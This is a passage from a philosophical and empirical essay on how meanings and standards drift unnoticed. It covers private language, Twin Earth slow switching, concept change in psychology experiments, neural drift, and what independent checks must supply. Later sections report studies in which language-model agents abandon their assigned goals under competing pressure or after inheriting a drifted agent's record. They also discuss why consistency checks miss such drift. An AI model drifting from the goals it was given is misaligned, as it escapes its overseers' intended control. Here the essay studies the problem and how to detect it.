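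If you remember telling yourself that "green" always stands for the same colour, the sceptic can ask what you meant by "colour", since that word could have had a similarly strange meaning. Any instruction you gave yourself about a word was itself in words, which also need interpreting.

A finite record of how someone has used a word is compatible with more than one meaning, so even a complete diary might not show whether a new use continues the old one. Kripke's sceptic concludes that there is no fact about what you meant, which is a stronger claim than this section needs. Wright doubts that anyone could live with that conclusion, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Wittgenstein calls the paradox a misunderstanding immediately after stating it.

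### Where every check ends

Ayer (1954), in *Can there be a private language?*, objected that public words face much the same problem. Suppose someone defines "puce" by a piece of coloured card, Law's example of a public standard. To use it, he has to recognise the card and see whether its colour matches the object. If he asks a friend instead, he has to recognise what the friend says. Every check ends in an act of recognition that he doesn't check further. If he may rely on recognition there, the diarist should be able to rely on it too when he writes "S".

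Putnam (1984) objected that Ayer and Bertrand Russell assume a basic act of recognition that connects a sign with things not currently before the mind, without explaining how it works. This is a fair criticism of their theory of meaning, but it does not remove the difficulty for anyone else.

Ayer is right that checking has to stop somewhere, as Alston also argued about perception. But a person can still discover a mistake by looking at the card. If he has come to think of puce as a kind of green, he will open the drawer and see that the puce card is not green. He relies on his eyes to see this, but the colour of the card does not depend on what he remembers. The diarist's memory of S gives him no similar way to discover a mistake.

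Public checks can fail when everyone shares the same error. Garrett notes that a whole community might go wrong in its use of a word, and he finds it implausible to rule this out by defining correct use as whatever the community does. If the whole community has gone wrong, asking more neighbours would not reveal the error, just as comparing BIPM's worn cylinders with one another would not reveal wear they all share.

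In section 270, Wittgenstein's diarist finds that whenever he writes "S", a manometer shows that his blood pressure has risen. He can now predict the reading from the sensation, and the manometer can prove him wrong. According to the encyclopedia, this check works only by making the word public, because "S" can now mean the sensation of rising blood pressure, and other people can learn that meaning.

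### Regularities in the diary

Simon Blackburn suggested in 1984 that the diarist could check his entries without any instrument if he named several sensations and noticed patterns among them. Bain (2004), in *Private Languages and Private Theorists*, gives a simple case. Suppose the diarist has found over a long period that three sensations always follow one another in the order 1, 2, 3 and then 1 again. One day he writes:

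1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, 1, 1, 3, 1, 2, 3.

The eighth entry breaks the pattern. If he changes it from 1 to 2, everything fits, so he has a reason to think he misidentified that sensation. An identification can therefore seem right to him without being right.

Crispin Wright replied in 1986 that such a pattern would have to be a very lucky one. He considered rules about which sensations occur within the same six minutes. For example, the diarist might have found that if sensation 1 is absent then sensation 2 is present, and that if sensation 3 is present then sensation 2 is absent. Suppose he then records that 1 was absent and that 2 and 3 were both present, which breaks the second rule. The simplest correction is to delete 3, because deleting 2 would break the first rule and require another change.

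But if he records all three as present, he can restore consistency by deleting either 2 or 3, and the rules give him no reason to choose one over the other. Wright argued that a set of rules gives the diarist a proper standard only if it can settle corrections to every kind of entry. He calculated that the chance of finding suitable rules for four kinds of sensation is one in 8,192.

Bain shows that this calculation leaves out much of what the diarist could use. The diarist could begin a new six-minute record every two minutes, so that each entry belonged to three overlapping records. A correction that repaired all three would then be better than one that repaired only some. He could also use rules about the order of sensations, which Wright did not count. The 1, 2, 3 pattern lets him correct any kind of entry. Bain adds that Wittgenstein seems to have thought a private language impossible,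 so showing that one is improbable would not be enough to defend him.

Bain's rejoinder succeeds against Wright, but it only lets the diarist find occasional slips, and he could still miss a consistent change. Suppose that overnight he begins to call every 1 a 2, every 2 a 3, and every 3 a 1. When the sensations come in the order 1, 2, 3, 1, he now writes 2, 3, 1, 2. That sequence follows the same rule as before, and since he made no entries while asleep, there is no break in the pattern. The program that tripled numbers passed the addition test for a similar reason. To find the change, the diarist would need at least one sensation he could identify independently of the pattern.

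People who think that "S" never had a meaning can also reject Blackburn's starting point. The diarist finds patterns in what he writes, and these are evidence about his sensations only if the signs already stand for something.

### Water on Twin Earth

In the diary, a word's meaning depends on the speaker's memory. Many philosophers think that the meaning of most words also depends on the speaker's surroundings, which can change without leaving any trace in memory.

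Hilary Putnam argued for this in the 1970s with a story about a distant planet called Twin Earth. It is just like Earth, and its inhabitants speak what sounds like English, but the liquid in its rivers and taps is XYZ, a different compound that looks and tastes the same as H₂O. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2013) describes a man on Earth called Oscar and his exact double on Twin Earth (ignoring the water in their bodies). Neither knows any chemistry, yet Oscar's word "water" refers to H₂O and his double's refers to XYZ.

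Oscar and his double are the same on the inside, so the difference in what they mean must come from something outside them. Externalism is the view that the content of a thought depends partly on the thinker's environment. Some philosophers reject it, and others hold that thoughts also have a "narrow" content that the environment does not affect.

The encyclopedia gives a real-world example. "Chicory" and "endive" name two salad greens, and British and American English use the names the opposite way round. A British and an American speaker who can't tell the plants apart may have the same picture in mind when they say "endive", but they refer to different plants.

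Tyler Burge used this idea in 1988 to describe what is now called slow switching. Someone secretly moves Oscar to Twin Earth while he sleeps. He drinks the tap water and talks to his neighbours without noticing any difference. At first his word "water" still refers to H₂O. But after he has used it for years to talk about XYZ with people who mean XYZ by it, externalists think it refers to XYZ. Oscar has kept using the same word in the same way, like the coding agent whose alias came to point to a different service.

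Oscar can't discover the change by examining his thoughts, because they seem the same to him as they would if he had stayed at home. If he had a chemist test the liquid, he would soon find out that something had happened. The philosophical dispute is about what he can know by reflection alone.

### What Oscar knows about his own thoughts

People usually assume that they know what they are thinking without investigating the world. In *Content and self-knowledge*, Boghossian (1989) argued that if a thought's content depends on its relations to other things, we could not know our own minds. For Oscar to know by reflection that he is thinking about H₂O, it seems he would have to rule out that he is thinking about XYZ, and reflection can't do that.

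Burge replies that some judgements about one's own thoughts can't be wrong. Suppose Oscar judges, "I am thinking, with this very thought, that water is wet." To make that judgement he has to think that water is wet, and that is all he is claiming. The thought he has and the thought he attributes to himself are both about H₂O on Earth and both about XYZ after the switch, so the judgement is true in either place.

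This reply applies only to Oscar's judgements about thoughts he is having at that moment, not to judgements about what he believes or wants in general. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Externalism and Self-Knowledge*, some critics also doubt that Oscar understands his thought well enough to count as knowing what it is.

It does not cover what Oscar thought last year, and Boghossian based a second argument on this. Suppose that before the switch Oscar knew that he was thinking that water is wet. The argument then goes:

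1. If Oscar has forgotten nothing, he still knows whatever he knew then.
2. He has forgotten nothing.
3. After the switch, he does not know that he had that thought about H₂O.
4. So he did not know it before the switch either.

The conclusion is startling because nothing was wrong with Oscar before anyone moved him. Philosophers have attacked each of the three premises.

One objection to the first premise is that people can lose knowledge without forgetting anything. A driver may know that the building ahead is a barn. If they then enter an area full of fake barns, they may no longer know that there is a barn nearby, even if there is one and they have forgotten nothing. Being switched could undermine Oscar's knowledge in the same way.

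Another group of replies concerns what happens to Oscar's memories. Peter Ludlow argued that they change along with his words, so that a memory stored on Earth as a thought about H₂O comes back as a thought about XYZ. One awkward result is that if Oscar now says he loved the taste of water as a child, he says something false, because he had never tasted XYZ. Ludlow defended the idea by arguing that such memories would be useful. Someone who learned on Earth that people can drown in water needs to remember, on Twin Earth, that they can drown in the local liquid. If memories do change like this, Oscar loses knowledge although nothing has happened to his brain. Whether that counts as forgetting is partly a matter of definition.

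Burge argued in 1998 that memory normally preserves the original content. On his view, when Oscar recalls last year's thought, he recalls a thought about H₂O, even though he now uses "water" to refer to XYZ. Oscar therefore still knows what he thought, and the third premise is false. More recently, Richardson complained in *Slow Switching And The Psychology Of Memory* that both the argument and the replies to it overlook scientific research on memory.

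According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Content and Justification*, Boghossian found it unacceptable to conclude that we don't know our own minds, but he still thought that nobody had satisfactorily explained how we know our thoughts if externalism is true.

Even if Burge is right, Oscar can't tell by reflection that his word has changed meaning. Externalists generally concede that he lacks what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls comparative knowledge, the ability to distinguish a thought about H₂O from one about XYZ. The judgement that can't be wrong doesn't help him detect the change, because it would be true either way.

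For most of our words, it seems reasonable not to rule out a secret move between planets, because nobody is being moved this way. But people do move between communities that use the same word differently. Ludlow's examples include "pragmatism", which stands for different but similar doctrines in different philosophical circles. Someone who changes circles may not notice that the word now stands for another doctrine.

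### Reasoning with two meanings

A change of meaning does no harm if a person uses the word only in its new sense. Oscar can order a glass of water on Twin Earth and get what he wants. He runs into trouble when he combines something he learned before the change with something he learned after it.

Boghossian described such a case in 1992. A man who has seen the singer Luciano Pavarotti floating in a lake on Earth is moved to Twin Earth without knowing it. Years later he reasons that whoever floats on water gets wet, that Pavarotti once floated on water, and that Pavarotti therefore got wet. If the general claim is about XYZ and his memory has kept its original content, then "water" means two different things in his argument, and he has equivocated. He can't find the mistake by rechecking the argument, however carefully.

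Whether he really equivocates depends on which theory of memory is correct.

| "Water" in the general claim | "Water" in the memory | What happens to the argument |
| --- | --- | --- |
| XYZ | H₂O | Both premises are true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them |
| XYZ | XYZ | The conclusion follows, but the memory is false |
| H₂O | H₂O | The conclusion follows, and both premises are true |

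Ludlow's account of memory would predict the second row. The third is possible if the man's general claim takes the meaning of "water" from his memory, so that he reasons about H₂O throughout. This would save the argument, but he cannot tell by reflection which row describes him.

Pavarotti got wet in all three cases, so the mistake happens to be harmless, but a similar one could do harm. Suppose an American child learns that she is allergic to endive. She moves to Britain, and after many years she uses "endive" as the British do. She remembers that she is allergic to endive, reads on a packet of salad that it contains chicory but no endive, and concludes that it is safe. But the British use "chicory" for the plant that made her ill. Both sentences she relied on were true when she learned them, and her logic looks faultless.

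She could easily find her mistake with help. A doctor could test her with the two plants, or a grocer who had worked in both countries could tell her about the names. Writing down "I am allergic to endive" as a child would not have protected her, because the note would contain the word whose meaning changed. A photograph of the plant, or its botanical name, would have helped more.

### Checking one's own reading of the rules

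AI systems often receive rules in ordinary language, which they have to interpret before they can check whether they are following them. In *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification*, Young (2026) asks how much computation a system needs to verify its interpretation.

Young represents a set of rules as a list of ambiguous terms, each with two possible meanings, and a list of constraints on which meanings can go together. A reading assigns one meaning to each term. Young's example has three rules: "be helpful", "be honest" and "protect privacy".

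| Term | First meaning | Second meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helpful | Do what users request | Serve users' best interests |
| Honest | Don't state falsehoods | Actively correct misconceptions |
| Privacy | Don't share data externally | Don't record conversations |

The meanings of "helpful", "privacy" and "honest" constrain each other in two ways. If "helpful" means doing what users request, "privacy" can't mean not recording conversations, because the system needs the conversation history to respond well. If "honest" means correcting misconceptions, "helpful" must mean serving users' best interests, because users may not have asked for corrections.

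Three terms with two meanings each give 2³ = 8 readings. If "helpful" means doing what users request, only the reading that takes the first meaning of every term satisfies both constraints. If "helpful" means serving users' best interests, neither constraint rules anything out, so all four combinations of the other two terms' meanings satisfy them. In total, five of the eight readings satisfy both constraints.

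Each new term doubles the number of readings, so 30 terms give more than a billion. A system might use a shortcut to avoid going through them all, and Young's proof concerns whether any shortcut always works. It relies on 3-SAT, a well-known problem about statements that can each be true or false. Given a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the statements satisfies every condition.

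Young shows how to turn any 3-SAT problem into a problem about interpreting rules. Each statement becomes an ambiguous term whose first meaning stands for false and whose second stands for true. Each condition becomes a constraint. For example, the condition about A, B and C would become "*helpful* means serving best interests, or *honest* means not stating falsehoods, or *privacy* means not recording". A reading that satisfies all the constraints exists exactly when the original conditions have a solution. The translation is quick, so a fast method for finding consistent readings would also give a fast method for solving 3-SAT.

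3-SAT is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed solution, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case, and most experts believe none exists. Young's problem is also NP-complete, because it is as hard as 3-SAT and a system can quickly check whether a given reading satisfies the constraints.

The proof is sound, but it concerns the worst cases among ever longer sets of rules, so it does not show that any particular set is hard to check. The three-rule example is easy both because it is short and because each of its constraints links just two terms. Fast methods exist for problems of that kind, however many terms they have. Young suggests that designers could keep rules manageable by making them depend on one another as little as possible.

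Young also proposes that if an AI system responds quickly to complicated rules, it can't have fully verified its interpretation. This doesn't follow from the proof alone. A computer can go through eight readings almost instantly, and programs for 3-SAT often solve very large problems quickly. Young answers that safety depends on the worst case, because attackers will look for inputs on which verification fails. That is a good reason not to assume the constraints will be easy, but it doesn't show that a given system faces hard ones.

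A more serious limitation is that the problem is only to decide whether a consistent reading exists. A system may find a reading that satisfies every constraint but differs from the one the rules' writer intended. In the example, five readings are acceptable, and each of the three terms could still have either of its two meanings. Young recognises this difficulty and defines a further problem of deciding whether all the acceptable readings agree on the terms that matter for safety. He conjectures that this is harder still, and recommends that a system stop or ask a person what the rules mean if it finds disagreement.

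Even if only one reading were left, it might be the wrong one, because the constraints come from someone's beliefs about the terms and the world. For example, if a system could respond well without keeping a history of the conversation, the first constraint would be mistaken and might have ruled out the reading the author intended.

A consistency check also can't reveal that a system's interpretation has changed. Suppose that on Monday a system takes "helpful" to mean serving users' best interests, "honest" to mean correcting misconceptions and "privacy" to mean not recording conversations. By Tuesday it has switched to the other meaning of each term. Both interpretations satisfy both constraints, so the system passes the check each day, even though on Tuesday it may record conversations that it wouldn't have recorded on Monday.

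Comparing a stored copy of Monday's reading with Tuesday's could miss this change, because the stored reading would also be in words, and the system's understanding of those words could change too. If the system recorded on Monday that "helpful" means serving users' best interests, but by Tuesday understood "best interests" as whatever users ask for, the two entries would match despite the change.

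## Measured shifts in concepts and goals

The system that read its rules differently on Monday and Tuesday was hypothetical, but researchers have measured similar shifts in people within a single laboratory session. They have also looked for them in patients' ratings of their own health, in the brains of mice and, more recently, in AI agents.

### When blue dots become rare

In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed 21 Harvard students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue. Each dot appeared for half a second, and the student then pressed a key for "blue" or "not blue". For one group, half of the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout. For the other, that share began to fall after 200 dots and was down to 6% after 350.

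The first group judged the dots the same way at the end as at the beginning. The second group began calling some dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Levari and colleagues named this prevalence-induced concept change, meaning that as instances of a concept become rarer, people widen the concept to include things they used to leave out.

Six more studies varied the design. In one, students decided whether computer-generated faces were threatening. In another, students played members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 research proposals, as the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching, tell them it was a natural remedy for itching, and record their reactions.

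| What people judged | What was different | Participants | Shift (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dots | Told that the share of blue might change | 21 | 12.50 (8.85 to 16.09) |
| Dots | Told that blue would become less common | 39 | 21.74 (17.83 to 25.77) |
| Dots | No request to be consistent | 91 in four groups | 21.98 (18.44 to 25.49) |
| Dots | Asked to be consistent | Same study | 27.84 (23.72 to 31.88) |
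| Dots | Asked to be consistent, with a prize | Same study | 15.34 (12.13 to 18.38) |
| Dots | Gradual fall | 37 in three groups | 15.92 (11.63 to 20.36) |
| Dots | Sudden fall | Same study | 15.26 (11.04 to 19.45) |
| Dots | Blue became more common | 22 | −8.13 (−12.31 to −4.05) |
| Faces | Threatening faces became rare | 48 | 4.84 (3.12 to 6.53) |
| Proposals | Unethical proposals became rare | 84 | 5.10 (3.09 to 7.10) |

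The last column is a regression coefficient that compares each group with one whose mix stayed the same. It is not a percentage of changed answers, and the values for dots, faces and proposals cannot be compared with one another. When blue dots became more common, the concept of blue narrowed.

Neither a warning nor a request for consistency prevented the shift. Students in one group could win $10 by being among the five most consistent, and they shifted about 30% less than the group with no special instructions. Levari and colleagues are right that payment did not eliminate the effect, but it seems to have reduced it, and a larger reward might reduce it further. Oddly, the students who were asked to be consistent without a prize shifted the most. These groups were small, and the analysis did not fully allow for differences between individuals, so the uncertainty intervals may be too narrow.

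The students were not obviously making a mistake. There is no correct answer to whether a bluish-purple dot is blue, and some concepts should change with what is available. A shopper should count speckled bananas as ripe when the yellow ones run out, but a police officer should not start to count jaywalking as assault because violent crime has fallen. The students who were asked to answer consistently did have a fixed standard, and they failed to meet it. The request could not help much if they were comparing each dot with a remembered boundary that had itself moved.

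### A correction that causes the error

One explanation is that people's self-checking moves the boundary between blue and purple. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, point out that people can keep rough track of how often they press each key. Suppose a woman has been pressing "blue" about 50 times in every 100 trials and now presses it only 10 times. She can't tell from that count alone whether there are fewer blue dots or she has become too strict. If she wrongly decides that she has become too strict, she will relax her standard and start calling purple dots blue.

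Lyu and colleagues analysed the answers of 51 people who judged online whether dots were blue, once with a message after every answer saying whether it was right and once without. The share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10% after 200 trials. People widened their concept of blue when they had no feedback, as in the earlier study, but narrowed it when they had feedback. A second experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes gave similar results, except that people who had the feedback trials first did not widen the concept in the later trials without feedback.

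Feedback therefore did not keep the boundary fixed. People who learned that most of their errors were false alarms became so cautious that they sometimes called even clearly blue dots "not blue". Studies of rare targets, such as weapons in luggage, usually find the same pattern, in which searchers tend to miss more targets as they become rarer. Feedback also requires somebody to know the right answers. In this experiment the researchers set them by drawing a line halfway along the range, but a radiologist examines a scan because the right answer is not yet known.

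The self-correction account does not easily explain one of the original results. Students who knew that blue dots would become less common had a good explanation for pressing "blue" less often, but their judgments still shifted. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who have such information do not adjust enough for it.

A rival explanation, range-frequency theory, holds that people judge each item by its place among the others they have recently seen. A bluish-purple dot looks bluer when nearly all the others are plainly purple. In support, Albrecht and Spektor's *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* cites a 2022 study by Levari, in which the effect shrank or disappeared when he extended the range of the rarer category so that ambiguous items kept their relative position. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, a conference abstract, reports that the mix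 of colours also changed how similar people thought the colours were, even when they weren't asked to categorise them, which suggests that the effect involves more than deciding which key to press.

Some of these shifts may not involve the meaning of a word. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, asked people to find a letter T among Ls. When Ts became rare, people given feedback missed more of them, while people without feedback reported more Ts that were not there. The people who reported these extra Ts had presumably become readier to say "yes" without redefining the letter, and the same could be true of some of the people judging dots.

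Albrecht and Spektor also trained a small neural network on a similar sequence of examples. It showed the opposite effect, missing 39% of the items in the rarer category. They conclude that simple learning from a sequence is not enough to produce the human effect. But they trained the network on correct labels, which is a kind of feedback, and people who get feedback also miss rare items.

### Who shifts, and whether the result repeats

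Some people's concepts shift less than others'. Devine, Neumann and colleagues (2020), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Older Adults*, repeated the dot and ethics tasks with 60 younger and 60 older adults, and the older adults' concepts shifted less. Their standards were not necessarily better, because a computational model suggested that they were more inclined to repeat their previous answers, which would keep their judgements steady even if their standards were unsound. Ammalainen and Eppinger later tested 81 people in *Confidence in Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* and found that those who were more confident before the change made fewer false alarms after it.

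Several laboratories have replicated the colour result, although a note on FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change* page mentions a student's failed attempt to replicate it online. The note gives no details, so it is weak evidence.

The best-documented failure concerns body size. In 2022, Devine and colleagues reported that young women who saw more and more thin bodies became more likely to judge other bodies overweight. Clearer Thinking, which reruns published psychology experiments, repeated the study with 201 women; the original had 419. The 2022 study found a coefficient of 3.85, while the repeat found 0.53, which was not distinguishable from zero.

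The replication's design may explain its result. The original researchers expected women to be least certain about bodies with a body mass index near 19.8, but the judgements most open to change were of bodies with an index between about 23 and 32. Those images belonged to the "overweight" set, which supplied only three of every 50 pictures in the later part of the experiment. If the program drew evenly from that set, each woman would have seen an image from the critical range only four or five times in her last 450 judgements. The replication therefore provides little evidence about whether the effect is real, though it leaves the original finding with less support.

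### A score that stays at 6

Doctors and researchers often ask people to rate their health, pain or abilities before and after some event, and treat the difference between the two ratings as the change. This works only if people use the scale the same way both times.

Robert Golembiewski and colleagues (1976), in *Measuring Change and Persistence in Human Affairs*, distinguished three kinds of change that can occur between two ratings. In alpha change, the condition itself changes while the scale stays the same. In beta change, the person recalibrates the scale, so that a 6 stands for a different amount than before. In gamma change, the person redefines the concept. For example, a patient who once took "health" to mean strength may later take it to mean being free of pain and able to see her grandchildren.

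Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz (1999) brought this idea into medicine in *Integrating response shift into health-related quality of life research*. They defined response shift as a change in what a person's self-evaluation means. It can come from recalibration, redefinition, or a change in values, as when friendships come to matter more to a patient than work.

Suppose a woman rates her health from 0 to 10, giving herself one point for every 100 metres she can walk without resting. Last year she could walk 600 metres, so she chose 6. This year she can walk only 400, but after months among much sicker people, she rates any given distance two points higher than before, so she chooses 6 again. Her doctor, who sees only the scores, concludes that her health has not changed.

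The then-test is meant to correct for this. At the second visit, the doctor asks her to rate her current health and to re-rate her health last year, presumably by the same standard. She remembers walking 600 metres, which she would now call an 8, and she rates her current health a 6. The difference between these ratings recovers the real decline of two points. The difference between the new 8 and her original rating of 6 for last year shows how far her scale has moved.

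The fresh rating is weak because it depends on memory. In the second column below, the woman's health and her scale have not changed, but she wrongly remembers being able to walk 800 metres.

| | Health fell and the scale moved | Only her memory is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance last year | 600 m | 600 m |
| Distance now | 400 m | 600 m |
| Distance she remembers from last year | 600 m | 800 m |
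| Rating last year | 6 | 6 |
| Rating now | 6 | 6 |
| Fresh rating of last year | 8 | 8 |

The three ratings are identical. People often misremember their earlier condition in a predictable direction, because they reconstruct the past from what they believe must have happened. Someone who expects an illness to make people worse may remember having been healthier than she was, and someone who has paid for a training course may remember having been less skilled than she was.

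The then-test also deals poorly with a redefined concept. If the woman now takes "health" to mean freedom from pain, she can rate both years by that meaning and the two ratings will be comparable, but she will no longer be answering the question she answered last year. A timed walk would distinguish the two columns of the table, though it would not measure her pain. It is not clear that she is mistaken to value different things now, since her quality of life depends partly on what she cares about.

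### Neurons that change while behaviour stays the same

Representational drift, which neuroscientists have found in animals, is close to the reverse of semantic drift. The neurons active during a familiar task change over days or weeks, although the task and the animal's behaviour stay the same.

Laura Driscoll and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Reorganization of Neuronal Activity Patterns in Parietal Cortex*, recorded the same neurons for weeks in mice running through a virtual maze they had already learned. Many neurons that had been active at one point in the maze later became active at another, or stopped being active at any particular point, while the mice kept choosing the correct turn. Yaniv Ziv and colleagues (2013) had found a similar turnover in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory and navigation. Only about 15 to 25% of the cells that marked places in one session did so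 in another, but those cells marked the same places, and there were enough of them to work out where the mouse was.

Sadeh and Clopath (2022) argued that part of the measured drift could come from unnoticed variation in an animal's behaviour, such as how much it moves, rather than from a change in the neural code.

Redundancy may help explain how the rest of the brain can still read a code that keeps changing. Suppose ten neurons fire when the mouse reaches a left turn, and a downstream cell responds if at least six of them do. Overnight, two of the ten stop firing at the turn and two others begin. The remaining eight are enough to trigger the downstream cell, which can then strengthen its connections to the two new neurons because they fired at the same time as the rest. After enough nights, all ten original neurons may have stopped firing at the turn, but the downstream cell still responds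 to it.

In *Self-healing codes* (2022), Michael Rule and Timothy O'Leary used simulations to show that a mechanism of this kind can follow a gradually changing code without any error signal from outside. Connections between the downstream cells helped further. If a cell for one position in the maze fires out of step with the cells for neighbouring positions, the circuit can use the mismatch as an internal error signal to correct that cell. The simulations show only that brains could work this way.

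These mechanisms preserve agreement among neurons, so they would miss a drift that all the neurons shared. If every neuron's preferred position moved 10 centimetres towards the exit, and the downstream cells moved with them, neighbouring neurons would still fire in the right order. Wittgenstein's diarist would likewise not notice if he renumbered all his sensations overnight. Small errors could also accumulate, because the downstream cell matches each day's code to the previous day's rather than to the original.

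A mouse with such an error would turn too early and run into a wall. In the maze experiments, the mice could see where they were and received rewards for correct turns, so they had outside information to correct them. Their steady performance is therefore not evidence that internal signals alone can keep the code aligned.

### Carrying a goal into a new model of the world

An artificial agent may have to change what its terms refer to when it learns something new. Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) describes this problem. An agent's ontology is its model of what exists and how those things behave. If designers state the agent's goal in terms of that model and the agent later adopts a better one, the things the goal mentions may have no exact counterpart in the new model.

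Suppose a heating agent's goal is to keep a house at 20 degrees, and its first model gives the house a single temperature. The agent then adopts a model with five rooms, which are at 22, 22, 20, 18 and 18 degrees. If "the house" means the average of the rooms, the goal is met, but if it means the coldest room, the house is 2 degrees too cold. The first model doesn't determine which reading is right, because it treats all the rooms as equally warm, and the two readings agree when they are.

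De Blanc proposed looking for a translation between the two models' states that makes the effects of actions as similar as possible. The agent can then value each state in the new model according to the old states it corresponds to. This uses the agent's information sensibly, but it may not be enough. If the furnace warms every room at the same rate, running it raises the average and the coldest temperature by the same amount, so both translations fit its effects equally well.

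The method could even reverse the goal in a symmetrical case. Suppose a robot's old model has two places, A and B, and one action that moves the robot from either place to the other. Its goal is to be at A. The new model has places X and Y and the same action. Matching A with X predicts the action's effects perfectly, but so does matching A with Y. The robot would need another fact, such as which place has a charger, to tell them apart.

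This agent is better placed than Oscar, whose word for water came to refer to something else through slow switching without his knowledge. It knows it has changed models, and while it still has both, it can list the cases where possible translations of its goal disagree and ask its designers about them. If it picks a translation and deletes the old model, later checks will compare its behaviour only with the translated goal. An agent that changes its model in many small steps might never reach a point where asking seems necessary, unless somebody re-examines its terms on a schedule.

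### Goal drift in language-model agents

Experiments on language-model agents have mostly measured the simpler matter of whether an agent keeps pursuing the goal it was given. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Rauno Arike and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal in a simulated stock-trading task, then exposed them to pressure towards competing goals. All the models they tested drifted to some extent. The best, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra supporting software, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. Drift tended to increase as the text grew longer and the models became more likely to continue patterns already in it.

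*Inherited Goal Drift*, by Achyutha Menon and colleagues (2026), reports that newer models did better in the same environment. But many of them began to drift when the researchers started them with the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted. The record of past actions can act as a competing standard for such an agent, which may follow a long run of earlier actions even when they conflict with its instructions.

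These measurements do not show why an agent left its goal. It might have lost track of the goal (commitment drift), or kept the goal but lost track of which object it was about (binding drift). *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, from August 2026, tries to separate the two by experiment. It uses an agent that plays interactive puzzle games, in which a language model suggests goals, theories and actions, and ordinary program code determines what the agent may treat as true. The code accepts a theory only if a prediction logged before an action matches what happens afterwards.

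Two parts of this program guard against the two kinds of drift. One stores a plan and keeps it available throughout the game. The other shows the model each current goal together with the object it concerns. The experiment removed each part in turn, with three runs per version. In every version, the program also worked out the plan the complete agent would have followed, without showing it to the model, so that the agent's actions could be compared with it.

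| Version | Right action, wrong object | Plan abandoned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | 0% | 0% |
| Without the link between goal and object | 0% | 0% |
| Without the stored plan | 0% | 100% |
| Without either | Not measurable | Not measurable |

The 100% comes from two runs of one game, since the third run never produced a plan to compare with. It is also less dramatic than it looks, because the agents without a stored plan could see their current goals but not the plan the program scored them against. The result shows that they did not arrive at the same plan on their own, not that they forgot a goal they once had.

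Removing the link between goal and object had no effect, either in this game or in a second one with more actions aimed at particular objects. The paper attributes this to the program code, which uses the coordinates of each click to identify the object clicked and discards the result if it was the wrong one. Binding drift therefore could not appear. The experiment makes a clear conceptual distinction between the two failures, but it produced only one of them.

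None of the agents completed a level in 52 runs, so the experiment can't show that keeping to a plan helped. Passing the prediction test also doesn't guarantee that a theory is true. If an agent believes that red tiles open doors, but every red tile it tries is also square, the theory that square tiles open doors would pass the same tests.

The scoring program initially had a fault. When one object lay inside another, it credited a click to whichever object came first in its list instead of to the smaller one. In one run it assigned 96 clicks to the wrong objects, which made the agent appear to be drifting when it was not.

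## What an outside check must supply

An outside check must supply information that differs depending on whether the agent's standard is sound or corrupted, and it must not fail for the same reason as what it checks. Being separate from the agent does not by itself make a check reliable. The program that scored the puzzle-playing agent was separate from it but still assigned 96 clicks to the wrong objects.

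An editor in another office can fail to meet the first requirement. Li and colleagues mention a report by the consultancy Deloitte, published by the Australian government, that contained a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment. As with a made-up bibliography entry, rereading the report would hardly have exposed the error, but anyone who opened the judgment could have found it. A university researcher eventually alerted the media.

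A second thermometer fails the second requirement if the factory adjusted it to the same faulty reference as the thermostat. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause makes several supposedly separate checks wrong in the same way.

### When two checkers share errors

Suppose two checkers each give a wrong yes-or-no verdict with probability *p*. If their errors are independent, both are wrong with probability *p*². The correlation *r* measures how far the errors go together, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for errors that always coincide. For two checkers with the same error rate, statisticians define it as

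*r* = (*P* − *p*²) / (*p*(1 − *p*)),

where *P* is the probability that both are wrong. Rearranging gives *P* = *p*² + *r* *p*(1 − *p*). The table uses *p* = 0.05.

| Correlation | Both wrong | Share of the first checker's errors that the second catches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.0025 | 95% |
| 0.3 | 0.0168 | 66.5% |
| 0.6 | 0.031 | 38% |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0% |

At a correlation of 0.6, the two checkers are wrong together about twelve times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. Making both more accurate reduces the number of errors but barely changes the share of the first checker's errors that the second one catches. If each errs only 1% of the time and the correlation is still 0.6, the second checker catches 39.6%, hardly more than before.

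### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Calculating the correlation between checkers' errors requires knowing when they were wrong, which their verdicts alone don't show. Software engineers had a practical reason to measure this correlation in N-version programming, which dates from 1978. Several people write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports new interest in the method because language models have made extra versions easy to produce.

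The idea came from hardware, where duplicate parts wear out at different times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that the same independence can't be taken for granted in software, where the faults are mistakes in design.

Knight and Leveson tested the assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two universities, in Virginia and Irvine, California, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million further cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which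 had already been through several million tests.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases. If the failures were independent, the individual failure rates would predict about 127 such cases. In two of them, eight programs failed at once.

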